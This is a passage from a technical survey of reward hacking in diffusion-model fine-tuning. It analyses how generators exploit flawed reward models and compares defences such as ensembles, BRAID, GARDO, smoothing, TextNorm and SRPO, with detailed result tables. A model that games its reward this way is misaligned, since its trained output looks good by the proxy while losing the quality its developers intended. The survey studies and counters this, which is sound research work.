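All five members came from the same pretrained network and the same data. If the network or the data gave them a common error, their scores would agree and the variance wouldn't reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues later tested language-model ensembles whose members also differ in their pretraining. The gold score comes from another reward model, so it too would miss any flaw that this model shares with the proxies.

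### Conservative fine-tuning of image generators

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, applied the same caution to images. They consider a developer who has a fixed set of rated images and can't collect new ratings during training. The reward model is then reliable only for images that resemble the rated ones. Their method, BRAID, estimates a margin of error $\hat g(x)$ for each predicted reward $\hat r(x)$, and trains the generator $p$ to maximise

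$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\hat r(x) - \hat g(x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator and $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

The two deductions guard against different failures. The KL penalty discourages images that the original generator would be unlikely to make, such as meaningless patterns. But the reward model may also badly overrate an image that looks natural if it is unlike anything in the rated set. The margin of error should be large for such images. Deducting it can't replace the KL penalty, because the margin doesn't draw on what the original generator has learned about natural images.

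Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove a related result for methods that train language models directly on preference data. In their example, the data contain many judgements about a good answer and hardly any about a bad one, and by chance an annotator prefers the bad one. With a probability of at least 10%, several standard methods then end up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these methods penalise distance from the starting model, but the penalty isn't enough to prevent the mistake.

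Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the opposite error, in which a good answer looks bad because the data contain too few judgements about it. Taking the lowest score does not correct this error and can make it worse. If one member of an ensemble that scores images underrates watercolours, the lowest score will underrate them too, however accurate the other members are.

BRAID estimates the margin in two ways. The bootstrap version trains several reward models on random resamples of the rated images and uses their lowest score as $\hat r - \hat g$. This is a worst-case reward whose models differ in their training data. The other version uses a Gaussian process on features from the reward model's last layer. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose error bars widen away from the data.

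The method has a guarantee if the true reward $r$ is always within $\hat g$ of the prediction $\hat r$. The cautious score $\hat r - \hat g$ then never exceeds the true reward, so the generator can't gain by finding images that the reward model overrates. Uehara and colleagues show that, with ideal optimisation, the trained generator's true reward minus the KL penalty is at most $2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\hat g(x)]$ below that of any other generator $\pi$. The trained generator therefore does nearly as well as any generator whose images the reward model can score accurately.

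The assumption behind this guarantee fails when the models share an error. If three resampled models all score a garish image 0.9 when its true value is 0.4, the lowest score is still 0.9, and the bound no longer holds.

For the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues trained reward models on AVA, a dataset of photographs with aesthetic ratings, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "cat" and "dog". Their gold score came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, but they set it to 0 when LLaVA, a vision-language model, didn't detect the requested object. They added this check because the predictor also gave high scores to near-identical images that didn't match the prompt. BRAID achieved a higher gold score than training on $\hat r$ alone with the same KL weight. In the run without the margin, the learned reward rose quickly while the images drifted from what the original generator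 would produce.

This is encouraging, but the reward models and the gold predictor both use CLIP features, so the gold score could miss errors that come from CLIP. The researchers also used a limited number of gold scores to choose settings such as the penalty strength and the stopping point, which a developer with only a fixed set of ratings couldn't do.

### When the rewards measure different qualities

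So far the rewards have all estimated the same quantity. Suppose instead that one standardised score rates beauty and the other checks the number of dogs. For the prompt "two dogs", a picture of three dogs scores 2 for beauty and −1 for the count. The lowest score is −1, and making the picture more beautiful doesn't raise it. Both scores may be correct, so the lowest score no longer expresses uncertainty. Training on it improves the weakest quality until another becomes the weakest.

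A developer might want to use only the lowest score, for instance if a picture with the wrong number of dogs is useless however good it looks. But improving any quality except the weakest doesn't raise the score. Which quality counts as weakest also depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each scale. And if the generator can't achieve one of the qualities for some prompts, such as a long passage of legible text, the reward for that quality may decide the ranking by itself.

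A variance penalty makes even less sense here. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, an image that scores 0 on both beauty and counting gets 0. An image that scores 5 on beauty and 0 on counting gets $2.5 - 0.5 \times 6.25 = -0.63$, so it ranks lower despite being more beautiful and no worse at counting.

### Using disagreement only as a warning

GARDO (He and colleagues, December 2025) trains the generator on a single proxy reward, such as OCR. It uses two auxiliary rewards, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, only to flag suspicious images, and it applies the KL penalty to those images alone. The reasoning is that penalising every image slows learning, and only images with misleading proxy scores need the penalty.

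To find them, GARDO compares each image's rank on the proxy with its ranks on the auxiliary rewards:

$$U(x_i) = w\big(\tilde R(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x_i)\big).$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ are the auxiliary rewards (with $K = 2$), and $w$ is the image's win rate within the batch. An image that beats 90% of the batch on OCR, 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward gets $U = 0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$. An image that beats 90% on all three gets 0, and one with poor lettering that does well on the other two gets a negative value. Unlike a variance penalty, $U$ is positive only when the proxy ranks the image higher than the other rewards do on average. Using ranks also removes the problem of scale.

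At the start of training, the KL penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. This share grows by a tenth if the batch's average $U$ rises above every value from the last 20 epochs. It shrinks by a tenth if the average falls below all of them. In practice, the share stayed around 10%.

He and colleagues call $U$ a measure of uncertainty, but this is a loose use of the word with an OCR proxy, because an ugly shop sign with perfect lettering gets a high $U$ even if all three scores are right. The gate finds images that score well on the proxy and badly on the other qualities. These may be exploits or just plain pictures with good lettering.

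GARDO makes two other changes. The KL penalty normally measures distance from the original generator, but GARDO replaces this reference with a copy of the current generator after 100 steps, or sooner if the KL term passes a small threshold. The penalty then limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it can eventually go. If the new reference already exploits the reward, the penalty helps preserve that behaviour. GARDO also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which reduces the advantage of near-duplicates. It measures this distance using features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

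The first table shows results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR. All runs except the last lasted 600 steps. "No std" means the advantage formula omits the division by the standard deviation.

| OCR training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
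| GRPO, no KL | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no KL, no std | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, KL 0.01, no std | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 21.03 |

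The second table gives the results for 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| GenEval training | GenEval score | HPSv3 | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL, no std | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
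| GRPO, KL 0.01, no std | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

The simplest of these remedies is to no longer divide by the standard deviation. This targets the magnified noise that Wang, Li and colleagues blame for reward hacking, but it helps only slightly. Plain GRPO lost 1.59 points of HPSv3 on the OCR task, and removing the division recovered 0.21 of them. On GenEval, it recovered 0.18 of the 2.97 points lost. The recovery should have been larger if magnified noise were the main cause of the damage in these runs.

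GARDO recovers far more while nearly matching plain GRPO on the proxy. But two of the held-out scores, aesthetic and ImageReward, come from the auxiliary rewards used to decide which images to penalise, so they aren't independent evidence. Of the other quality scores on GenEval, CLIP score ends above the original model's, PickScore ends slightly below it, and HPSv3 ends at 9.27, below the original's 9.70. He and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below the starting model's. If HPSv3 is taken as the true reward, a little reward hacking remains on GenEval with GARDO, although it avoids about 85% of the loss. On the OCR task, HPSv3 was just above the original model's after 600 steps but below it by 1,400.

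With an ordinary KL penalty of 0.01, HPSv3 stayed higher than with GARDO on both tasks, but the model learned the proxy more slowly. On GenEval, it reached 0.81 in the time it took to reach 0.95 with GARDO. GARDO doesn't remove the trade-off between HPSv3 and the trained skill, but it offers a better one if the developer cares a lot about that skill.

The results were stronger with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need the probabilities of denoising steps. After 400 training steps on GenEval, GARDO scored 0.95 with an HPSv3 of 12.17. An ordinary KL penalty gave a GenEval score of 0.72 and an HPSv3 of 11.51 after the same number of steps, and 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200. Diversity still fell by a third from the original model's level, to 14.57.

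GARDO also did better on a counting task beyond its training range. He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model got 1% of these right, GRPO without a KL penalty got 28%, and GARDO got 38%. With eleven objects the difference was small: GRPO got 15% and GARDO 18%.

The experiments don't show which part of GARDO contributes most to the recovery. Adding the diversity term raises HPSv3 on GenEval from 8.61 to 9.27, about a quarter of the total recovery. The rest comes from the gate and the moving reference together, and neither the main table nor the appendix separates their effects. A control that penalised a random 10% of images would have shown whether disagreement between the rewards matters.

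He and colleagues also compared GARDO with a weighted sum of 0.8 for OCR, 0.1 for the aesthetic predictor and 0.1 for ImageReward, without a KL penalty. The OCR reward rose much more slowly with the weighted sum, which they take as evidence for their approach. But they report only the OCR reward for this comparison. We might expect a generator trained on looks as well as lettering to learn lettering more slowly, and without held-out scores we don't know whether the weighted sum produced better or worse images than GARDO.

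### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

An ensemble takes extra memory and computing time because every member has to score every output. GARDO keeps both low by using two small, existing reward models. For language models, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises the same concern about ensembles and proposes a lightweight uncertainty estimate that developers can add to an existing reward model.

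Another option is to average the weights of the reward models instead of their scores. If $M$ reward models with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ start from the same pretrained network, a developer can compute

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

and run one network in place of $M$. The best-known version is WARM (weight averaged reward models). This saves computation, but a single network gives a single score, so there is no lowest score to take and no variance to penalise.

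Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared weight averaging with ensembles during PPO training of a language model. Their own method takes a language model fine-tuned on example answers, copies parts of it into eight "experts", trains the result as a reward model, and then merges the experts into one network by a weighted average. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. The versions that used four or six experts at a time during reward-model training generally achieved higher gold scores than WARM and ensembles using the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty. These versions reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles and WARM can remain vulnerable when the individual reward models share biases. They did not test any of these methods on images.

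Smoothing, by contrast, does have results on images. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use a single reward model and replace an image's score with the lowest score among very similar images:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

The program uses the gradient to find the small pixel change that lowers the score fastest, then trains the generator on the altered image's score. Before computing each update, it also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward. The reward model's weights stay fixed. The pixel change and the weight shift each have a size of 0.01.

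Smoothing, which here means scoring an image by its worst near-copy, works against exploits whose high scores depend on fine details. Suppose an ordinary image scores 1 and its worst near-copy scores 0.9, while an exploit scores 2 but drops to 0.5 after an invisible pixel change. Smoothing ranks the ordinary image higher. But if the exploit is strong colour, its worst near-copy has equally strong colour and may still score 1.9. Smoothing can't remove an error that affects all similar images, just as an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share.

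Kim and Sim call a reward sharp at an image if small changes to the image lower its score a lot. During one training run on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking, because sharpness and these scores could both change during training without one affecting the other.

The training results are more informative. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp, a backpropagation method, using HPSv2 as the reward. PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21 without smoothing and rose to 21.53 with it. HPSv2.1 rose from 23.57 to 24.93 without smoothing and to 32.02 with it. Smoothing also improved the trained score a lot, so part of the gain may come from better optimisation rather than less hacking.

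The effect was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3. Another backpropagation method, DRTune, lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33, and smoothing brought it to 22.41. DRTune's ImageReward results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are harder to use because two of the paper's tables give different figures for the same run with smoothing (1.452 and 0.903). A study with 17 people supported the method, but Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions.

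Developers can combine smoothing with a weighted sum. When Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor together, smoothing raised the held-out ImageReward score from 1.192 to 1.268 with DRTune, and from 1.198 to 1.226 with ReFL. The method currently needs a differentiable reward, which rules out OCR and object counts.

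## How does comparing a prompt with contrasting prompts correct an overconfident reward?

A reward model can give a high score to an attractive image that doesn't match its prompt. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows an example in which the reward model HPSv3 scored a colour image higher than a black-and-white one, even though the prompt was for a White House hallway with a "black and white film aesthetic". Training on such a reward can make the generator ignore prompts more often. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large once on HPSv3 and once on a newer reward model. In both runs, the images eventually converged on high-scoring styles and followed the prompts less closely.

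One way to check an image's score is to compare it with the same image's scores for contrastive prompts, which are worded like the original but have a different meaning. If an image scores 0.30 for "two dogs" and 0.29 for "three dogs", the first score is weak evidence that it shows two dogs. Kim and colleagues use this comparison in TextNorm (textual normalisation), which replaces the raw score with a confidence-normalised reward.

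### How TextNorm calculates the reward

Let $R(x,c_0)$ be the raw score of image $x$ for its own prompt $c_0$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the contrastive prompts. The normalised reward is a softmax:

$$R_{\text{norm}}(x,c_0) = \frac{\exp\big(R(x,c_0)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(R(x,c_0)/\tau\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp\big(R(x,c_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ determines how far ahead the original prompt must be for the reward to approach 1. Here are two images for the same prompt, with $\tau = 0.01$:

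| Image | Own prompt | Contrast 1 | Contrast 2 | Contrast 3 | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

For image A, the original prompt scores 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 higher than the three contrasting prompts. With these gaps divided by $\tau$, the reward is $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2} + e^{-10})$, or about 0.67. For image B, the gaps are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10, and the reward is $1/(1 + e^{-4} + e^{-5} + e^{-10})$, or about 0.98, so image B gets the higher reward despite its lower raw score.

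The third contrast has almost no effect on either result, which is why a short list of contrasts can be enough, although an exact calculation would need every prompt with a different meaning. Kim and colleagues assume that prompts unlike the original in both wording and meaning will score too low to matter, and report that their tests support this.

The temperature has to suit the reward model's scale. At $\tau = 0.1$, A and B would get 0.32 and 0.38, which hardly separates them. At $\tau = 0.001$, both would get more than 0.999. The reward also depends on the number of contrasts. An image that scores the same for every prompt gets 0.25 with three contrasts and 0.05 with twenty, so the reward is not the probability that the image is correct. It can be used to compare images for one prompt, but not across prompts with different numbers of contrasts.

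The softmax also limits how much the generator can gain from a very high score. Raising image A's score for its own prompt by 0.01 increases the normalised reward from 0.67 to 0.84, but the same change to image B increases it only from 0.98 to 0.99. With the raw score, both changes would increase the reward equally. This limit works like Promptist's cap on CLIP similarity, though GRPO can magnify the small remaining differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

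The comparison also lets a generator raise its reward by lowering the contrast scores. If all three of image A's contrast scores fell by 0.02, its reward would rise to 0.94 with no change in its score for the original prompt. This is a real improvement if the picture now looks less like three dogs, but an exploit if the change only affects the reward model's scores.

### Choosing the contrasts

For a simple prompt such as "three dogs", the developer can produce contrasts with a simple rule, such as changing the number. For more complicated prompts, Kim and colleagues use GPT-4. They sort prompts into eight categories, such as counting, colours and spatial relations, and give GPT-4 example contrasts based on mistakes that image generators often make. For "Four cars on the street", the examples have two, three, five and six cars. For "A blue bird and a brown bear", one example has a blue bear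 and a brown bear but no bird.

These contrasting prompts test the reward on errors the generator is likely to make. A generator asked for a blue bird and a brown bear may well paint the bear blue, so a reward that can't distinguish "brown bear" from "blue bear" will be unreliable for that prompt.

A good contrasting prompt must not describe any image that satisfies the original prompt, but some of the examples do. One contrast for "Greek statue of a man tripping over a cat" is "Greek statue of a man", and one for "An umbrella on top of a spoon" is "A spoon." A correct image also fits the shorter prompt, so the reward model may score it highly for both, and the softmax will then reduce its reward.

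### Combining normalised scores

Kim and colleagues normalise ImageReward and PickScore separately and then combine them. For prompts that pair two objects, they take the mean. For other prompts, they also apply the variance penalty, weighted by $\lambda$.

They give an example where PickScore is the weaker judge. The prompt was "a deer and an orange", and one image received these scores:

| Prompt | PickScore | ImageReward |
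|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 0.232 | 1.750 |
| a deer | 0.207 | −0.028 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.236 | 0.867 |
| a deer-like orange | 0.221 | 1.454 |
| an orange-like deer | 0.222 | 1.023 |

PickScore gives its highest score to "a deer and two oranges", while ImageReward gives its highest score to the original prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that $\tau$ is 0.01 for PickScore and 0.1 for ImageReward, whose scores vary much more. The normalised rewards are then 0.31 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.63 and a variance of 0.10. With $\lambda = 1$, the final reward is 0.52.

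Normalising first makes the combination safer in two ways. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ImageReward no longer dominates the average. And with two normalised scores and $\lambda = 1$, the scores never differ by more than 1, so raising one can't lower the combined reward, although it can with raw scores.

### What the softmax cancels

The formula also determines which kinds of bias TextNorm can remove. Suppose a raw score is the sum of a term for how well the image matches the prompt and a term that depends on the image alone:

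$$R(x,c) = M(x,c) + G(x).$$

The second term could include a preference for gloss or strong colours. Substituting this into the softmax puts a factor of $\exp(G(x)/\tau)$ in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$R_{\text{norm}}(x,c_0) = \frac{\exp\big(M(x,c_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{m} \exp\big(M(x,c_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

If gloss added 0.05 to all four of image A's scores, the image's reward would still be 0.67. A generator can't raise this reward by making images glossier unless the gloss affects some prompts' scores more than others.

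But $G(x)$ also includes real quality. If a sharp, well-lit picture of two dogs gains the same amount for every prompt, that gain cancels too. The same applies to freedom from artefacts, for which Hong and colleagues use a separate reward. A developer who wants pictures to be both correct and beautiful therefore needs another reward for beauty, or a KL penalty.

This argument follows from the formula and assumes that the two terms add. If some feature of an image instead doubled all its scores, the gaps between prompts would double too, and image A's reward would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. The softmax also can't cancel an exploit tied to the words of the prompt. For example, painting the words "two dogs" across the picture could raise the score for "two dogs" more than the score for "three dogs".

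### Agreement with human labels

To test the method, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment). It contains 550 prompts and 27,500 images, 50 per prompt, generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. One hundred prompts come from existing collections, 150 ask for one to six of an object, and 300 ask for two different objects. Three annotators decided by majority vote whether each image was a good or bad match for its prompt. They considered image quality only if it was poor enough to affect the match. About 42% of the images were judged good matches.

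The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a reward gives a good image a higher score than a bad image for the same prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the table, "TextNorm" means the full method with both reward models.

| Reward | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
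| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm does best on all three sets. Its lead over the best single model is 0.076 on counting and 0.027 on the mixed prompts. The larger lead on counting fits the method, since changing a number gives a clear contrast, while it's harder to find one for a "minnie mouse and baby shark cartoon".

The gains are larger among the images with the highest scores, which matter most for selection. For counting prompts, average precision over the five top-scoring images rises from 0.711 with PickScore to 0.877 with TextNorm. For prompts with two objects, it rises from 0.848 to 0.944.

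Results for individual prompts are much less consistent. For six airplanes, AUROC is 0.33 with PickScore and 0.98 with TextNorm. For one automobile, it is 1 with PickScore and only 0.08 with TextNorm. A better average therefore doesn't mean a better reward for every prompt, though each figure comes from just 50 images, which may have included very few good or bad ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. AUPRC in the table below is the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a reward separates good images from bad ones.

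| Reward | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| PickScore, random contrasts | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| PickScore, contrasts from a language model | 0.780 | 0.704 |
| The same, with the ensemble | 0.822 | 0.752 |

Carefully chosen contrasts raise AUROC by 0.016 and AUPRC by 0.035. Adding the ensemble raises them by a further 0.042 and 0.048, so most of the AUROC gain comes with the ensemble. The table has no row for an ensemble of ImageReward and PickScore without normalisation. Averaging the two on a common scale might have achieved much of the improvement, so we can't tell how much the contrasts contribute to the full method.

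Using random contrasting prompts makes the reward worse than using none. Unrelated prompts don't test for the errors the generator is likely to make, but an image's scores for them still vary, which adds noise to the reward.

Even a well-chosen contrasting prompt helps only if the reward model can distinguish it from the original. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tests common reward models on visual understanding, where chance accuracy is 50%. PickScore was between 50.6% and 52.8% accurate on three of the tests. HPSv3 did substantially worse than the vision-language model it was fine-tuned from, so training on human preferences can weaken the ability that TextNorm needs. Using an ensemble doesn't help if neither of its models can distinguish the two prompts.

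### Selection and training with TextNorm

Human raters compared images that TextNorm and the other rewards had selected for 90 prompts. TextNorm won two to three times as often as it lost against ImageReward and PickScore on how well the images matched their prompts. The quality of its images was similar or slightly worse. Selection tests the reward most directly because the generator's weights stay the same.

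Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts. In the supervised version, the generator made 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest rewards, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Raters compared 60 sets of four images from the trained generators. The generator trained on TextNorm had about twice as many wins for prompt match as the original generator and the generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore. The quality of its images was comparable or slightly better.

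DDPO, the policy-gradient method, produced a larger improvement in prompt match but lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned prompt match, and reinforcement learning optimised that goal more strongly. The cancellation argument suggests another reason. If the normalised reward gives little or no credit for quality, it does little or nothing to prevent quality from falling while the match stays the same. Supervised training is less prone to this problem because it learns only from images that the original generator made.

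These results support the method, but the tests are narrow. The 30 training prompts came from TIA2, which Kim and colleagues had also used to tune the temperature and the disagreement penalty. Raters judged images for those same 30 prompts. The researchers also used each reward to choose the stopping point for its own training run, taking the earliest checkpoint at which the most images outscored the original generator's. A poor reward could therefore do badly both because it trained the generator poorly and because it led to a bad stopping point.

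The human ratings also cover only the chosen checkpoints, so they don't show whether longer training would have kept improving prompt match or eventually reduced it while the normalised reward rose. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is much older than the flow models used in recent experiments, and it makes different mistakes.

### Subtracting a negative wording

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use contrasting prompts for a different purpose. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed ones. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), scores the same image with a positive and a negative version of the prompt and uses the difference:

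$$R_{\text{rel}}(x,c) = R(x,c^{+}) - R(x,c^{-}).$$

The positive version $c^{+}$ might add "Realistic photo" to the prompt, and the negative version $c^{-}$ might add "CG Render". For CLIP-style reward models, subtracting the negative version's score from the positive version's is the same as comparing the image's vector with the difference between the two text vectors. A colour bias that adds the same amount to both scores cancels, just as it does in the softmax.

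Much of the prompt match also cancels, because SRPO changes the prompt's style but keeps its content. Both versions contain "two dogs", so a picture with the right number of dogs gains in both scores. The remaining difference is mainly between a photograph and a computer rendering. TextNorm changes the prompt's content instead, so its comparison keeps the information about whether the image matches the prompt.

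Suppose a natural-looking image scores 0.31 for the positive wording and 0.27 for the negative one, and a glossy image scores 0.34 and 0.33. The glossy image wins on either score alone, but the natural one wins on the difference, by 0.04 to 0.01. Shen and colleagues also offer a softer version:

$$R_k(x,c) = (1-k)\,R(x,c^{-}) + k\,R(x,c^{+}).$$

The two weights add up to 1, so a bias common to both scores now counts once instead of cancelling, while the difference between the scores counts $k$ times. The natural image gets the higher combined score only if $k$ is above 2.

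With a single contrast, subtraction and the softmax rank images in the same order, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores and rises with it. They therefore select the same image in best-of-n, but they can affect training differently. At $\tau = 0.01$, increasing the difference from 0 to 0.01 raises the softmax from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the softmax only from 0.98 to 0.99. Subtraction raises the reward equally in both cases, so it doesn't level off once an image is realistic enough.

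With several contrasts, the softmax also differs from subtracting their average score because it depends mostly on the highest-scoring contrast. Image A in the first example gets a modest reward because one contrast is only 0.01 behind. Subtracting the average of its three contrasts would give a lead of 0.043, which obscures how close the nearest one is.

### What SRPO achieved

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. They also developed Direct-Align, a training method that adds known noise to a finished image and uses the same noise to help reconstruct it. This lets the reward gradient reach early denoising steps, where errors in predicting the finished image would otherwise be large. SRPO combines Direct-Align with the relative reward.

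Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated the results on 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of images rated "excellent". DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO for image generators.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
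| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all raised HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores, but people rated their images excellent less often than the original generator's. SRPO hardly changed either score, yet people rated its images much higher. A developer who relied on those two reward models would have rejected the generator that people rated best.

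The relative reward seems to be responsible for most of the improvement, since the Direct-Align row shows only 5.9% for realism with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score. SRPO also applies its positive and negative rewards at different denoising steps, but Shen and colleagues found that a direct subtraction was only slightly worse. GenEval fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. We would expect this if most of the prompt match cancels, because the reward would then do little to improve it.

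The size of the gain partly reflects SRPO's goal of making images look realistic. Annotators were told to mark images down for oily surfaces, excessive colour and overly simple textures, and the other methods' rewards included no instruction to favour realism. The results table doesn't include an experiment with "Realistic photo" added to the prompt but no negative wording, which would have separated the effect of asking for realism from the effect of subtraction.

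Shen and colleagues also tried the method with PickScore and plain CLIP. It improved realism with both, though less with CLIP, and they observed no reward hacking. The method works less well when the reward model doesn't recognise the added words. "Painting" is common in the HPSv2 training data and worked best, but "Cyberpunk" is rarer there and led to grid-like artefacts. Tencent, whose researchers helped develop SRPO, has since used the method in a larger system. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as part of the final training stage, alongside a second method also meant to improve realism and clarity.

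Shen and colleagues criticise using weighted sums to balance opposite biases, for example by adding CLIP score, which favours dark images, to HPSv2.1, which favours saturated ones. They argue that this compromises between the two biases without removing either. Subtracting one model's scores for an image under two contrasting prompts can remove a bias completely, but only if the bias affects both scores equally.

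### When the contrast measures quality itself

CLIP-IQA, an older image-quality score, uses the same idea. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022), which introduced the score, found that an image's similarity to "Good photo" alone agreed poorly with human ratings. Comparing the image with both "Good photo" and "Bad photo" worked much better.

Better agreement with people on existing images did not make the score safe to optimise. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, used CLIP-IQA to train systems for super-resolution, which turn small or blurry pictures into larger, sharper ones. These systems build on text-to-image generators. For one of them, DiT4SR, training on CLIP-IQA gave these results on a set of real photographs:

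| Score | Before | After training on CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (the proxy) | 0.550 | 0.596 |
| MUSIQ | 68.07 | 66.79 |
| MANIQA | 0.661 | 0.642 |
| LIQE | 3.977 | 3.856 |

The other three image-quality scores all fell. The trained systems produced images with local artefacts and a painterly look. The same pattern appeared with two other super-resolution systems and on three other sets of photographs.

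The contrast didn't prevent this because it removes only what raises both scores equally. If a false texture raises CLIP's score for "good photo" and lowers its score for "bad photo", both changes increase the reward. TextNorm avoids this problem by contrasting numbers, objects and colours, though it can still reward a mistake about any of those. SRPO is more vulnerable to it because its positive and negative wordings also describe how the image should look.

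### Comparing a generator's errors with and without the prompt

*CANDOR* applies the idea without a separate reward model. It builds on the method in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), which adds noise to a generator's own image and rewards the generator for recovering that noise accurately. The hope is that an image the generator can denoise well will also match its prompt.

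But plain images are easier to denoise. *CANDOR* measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Among images for the same prompt, the self-confidence reward had a correlation of about −0.75 with complexity, and it ranked correct images above incorrect ones only about half the time. The new method compares the error with the prompt to the error without it:

$$D(x,c) = \log \mathrm{MSE}(x,\varnothing) - \log \mathrm{MSE}(x,c).$$

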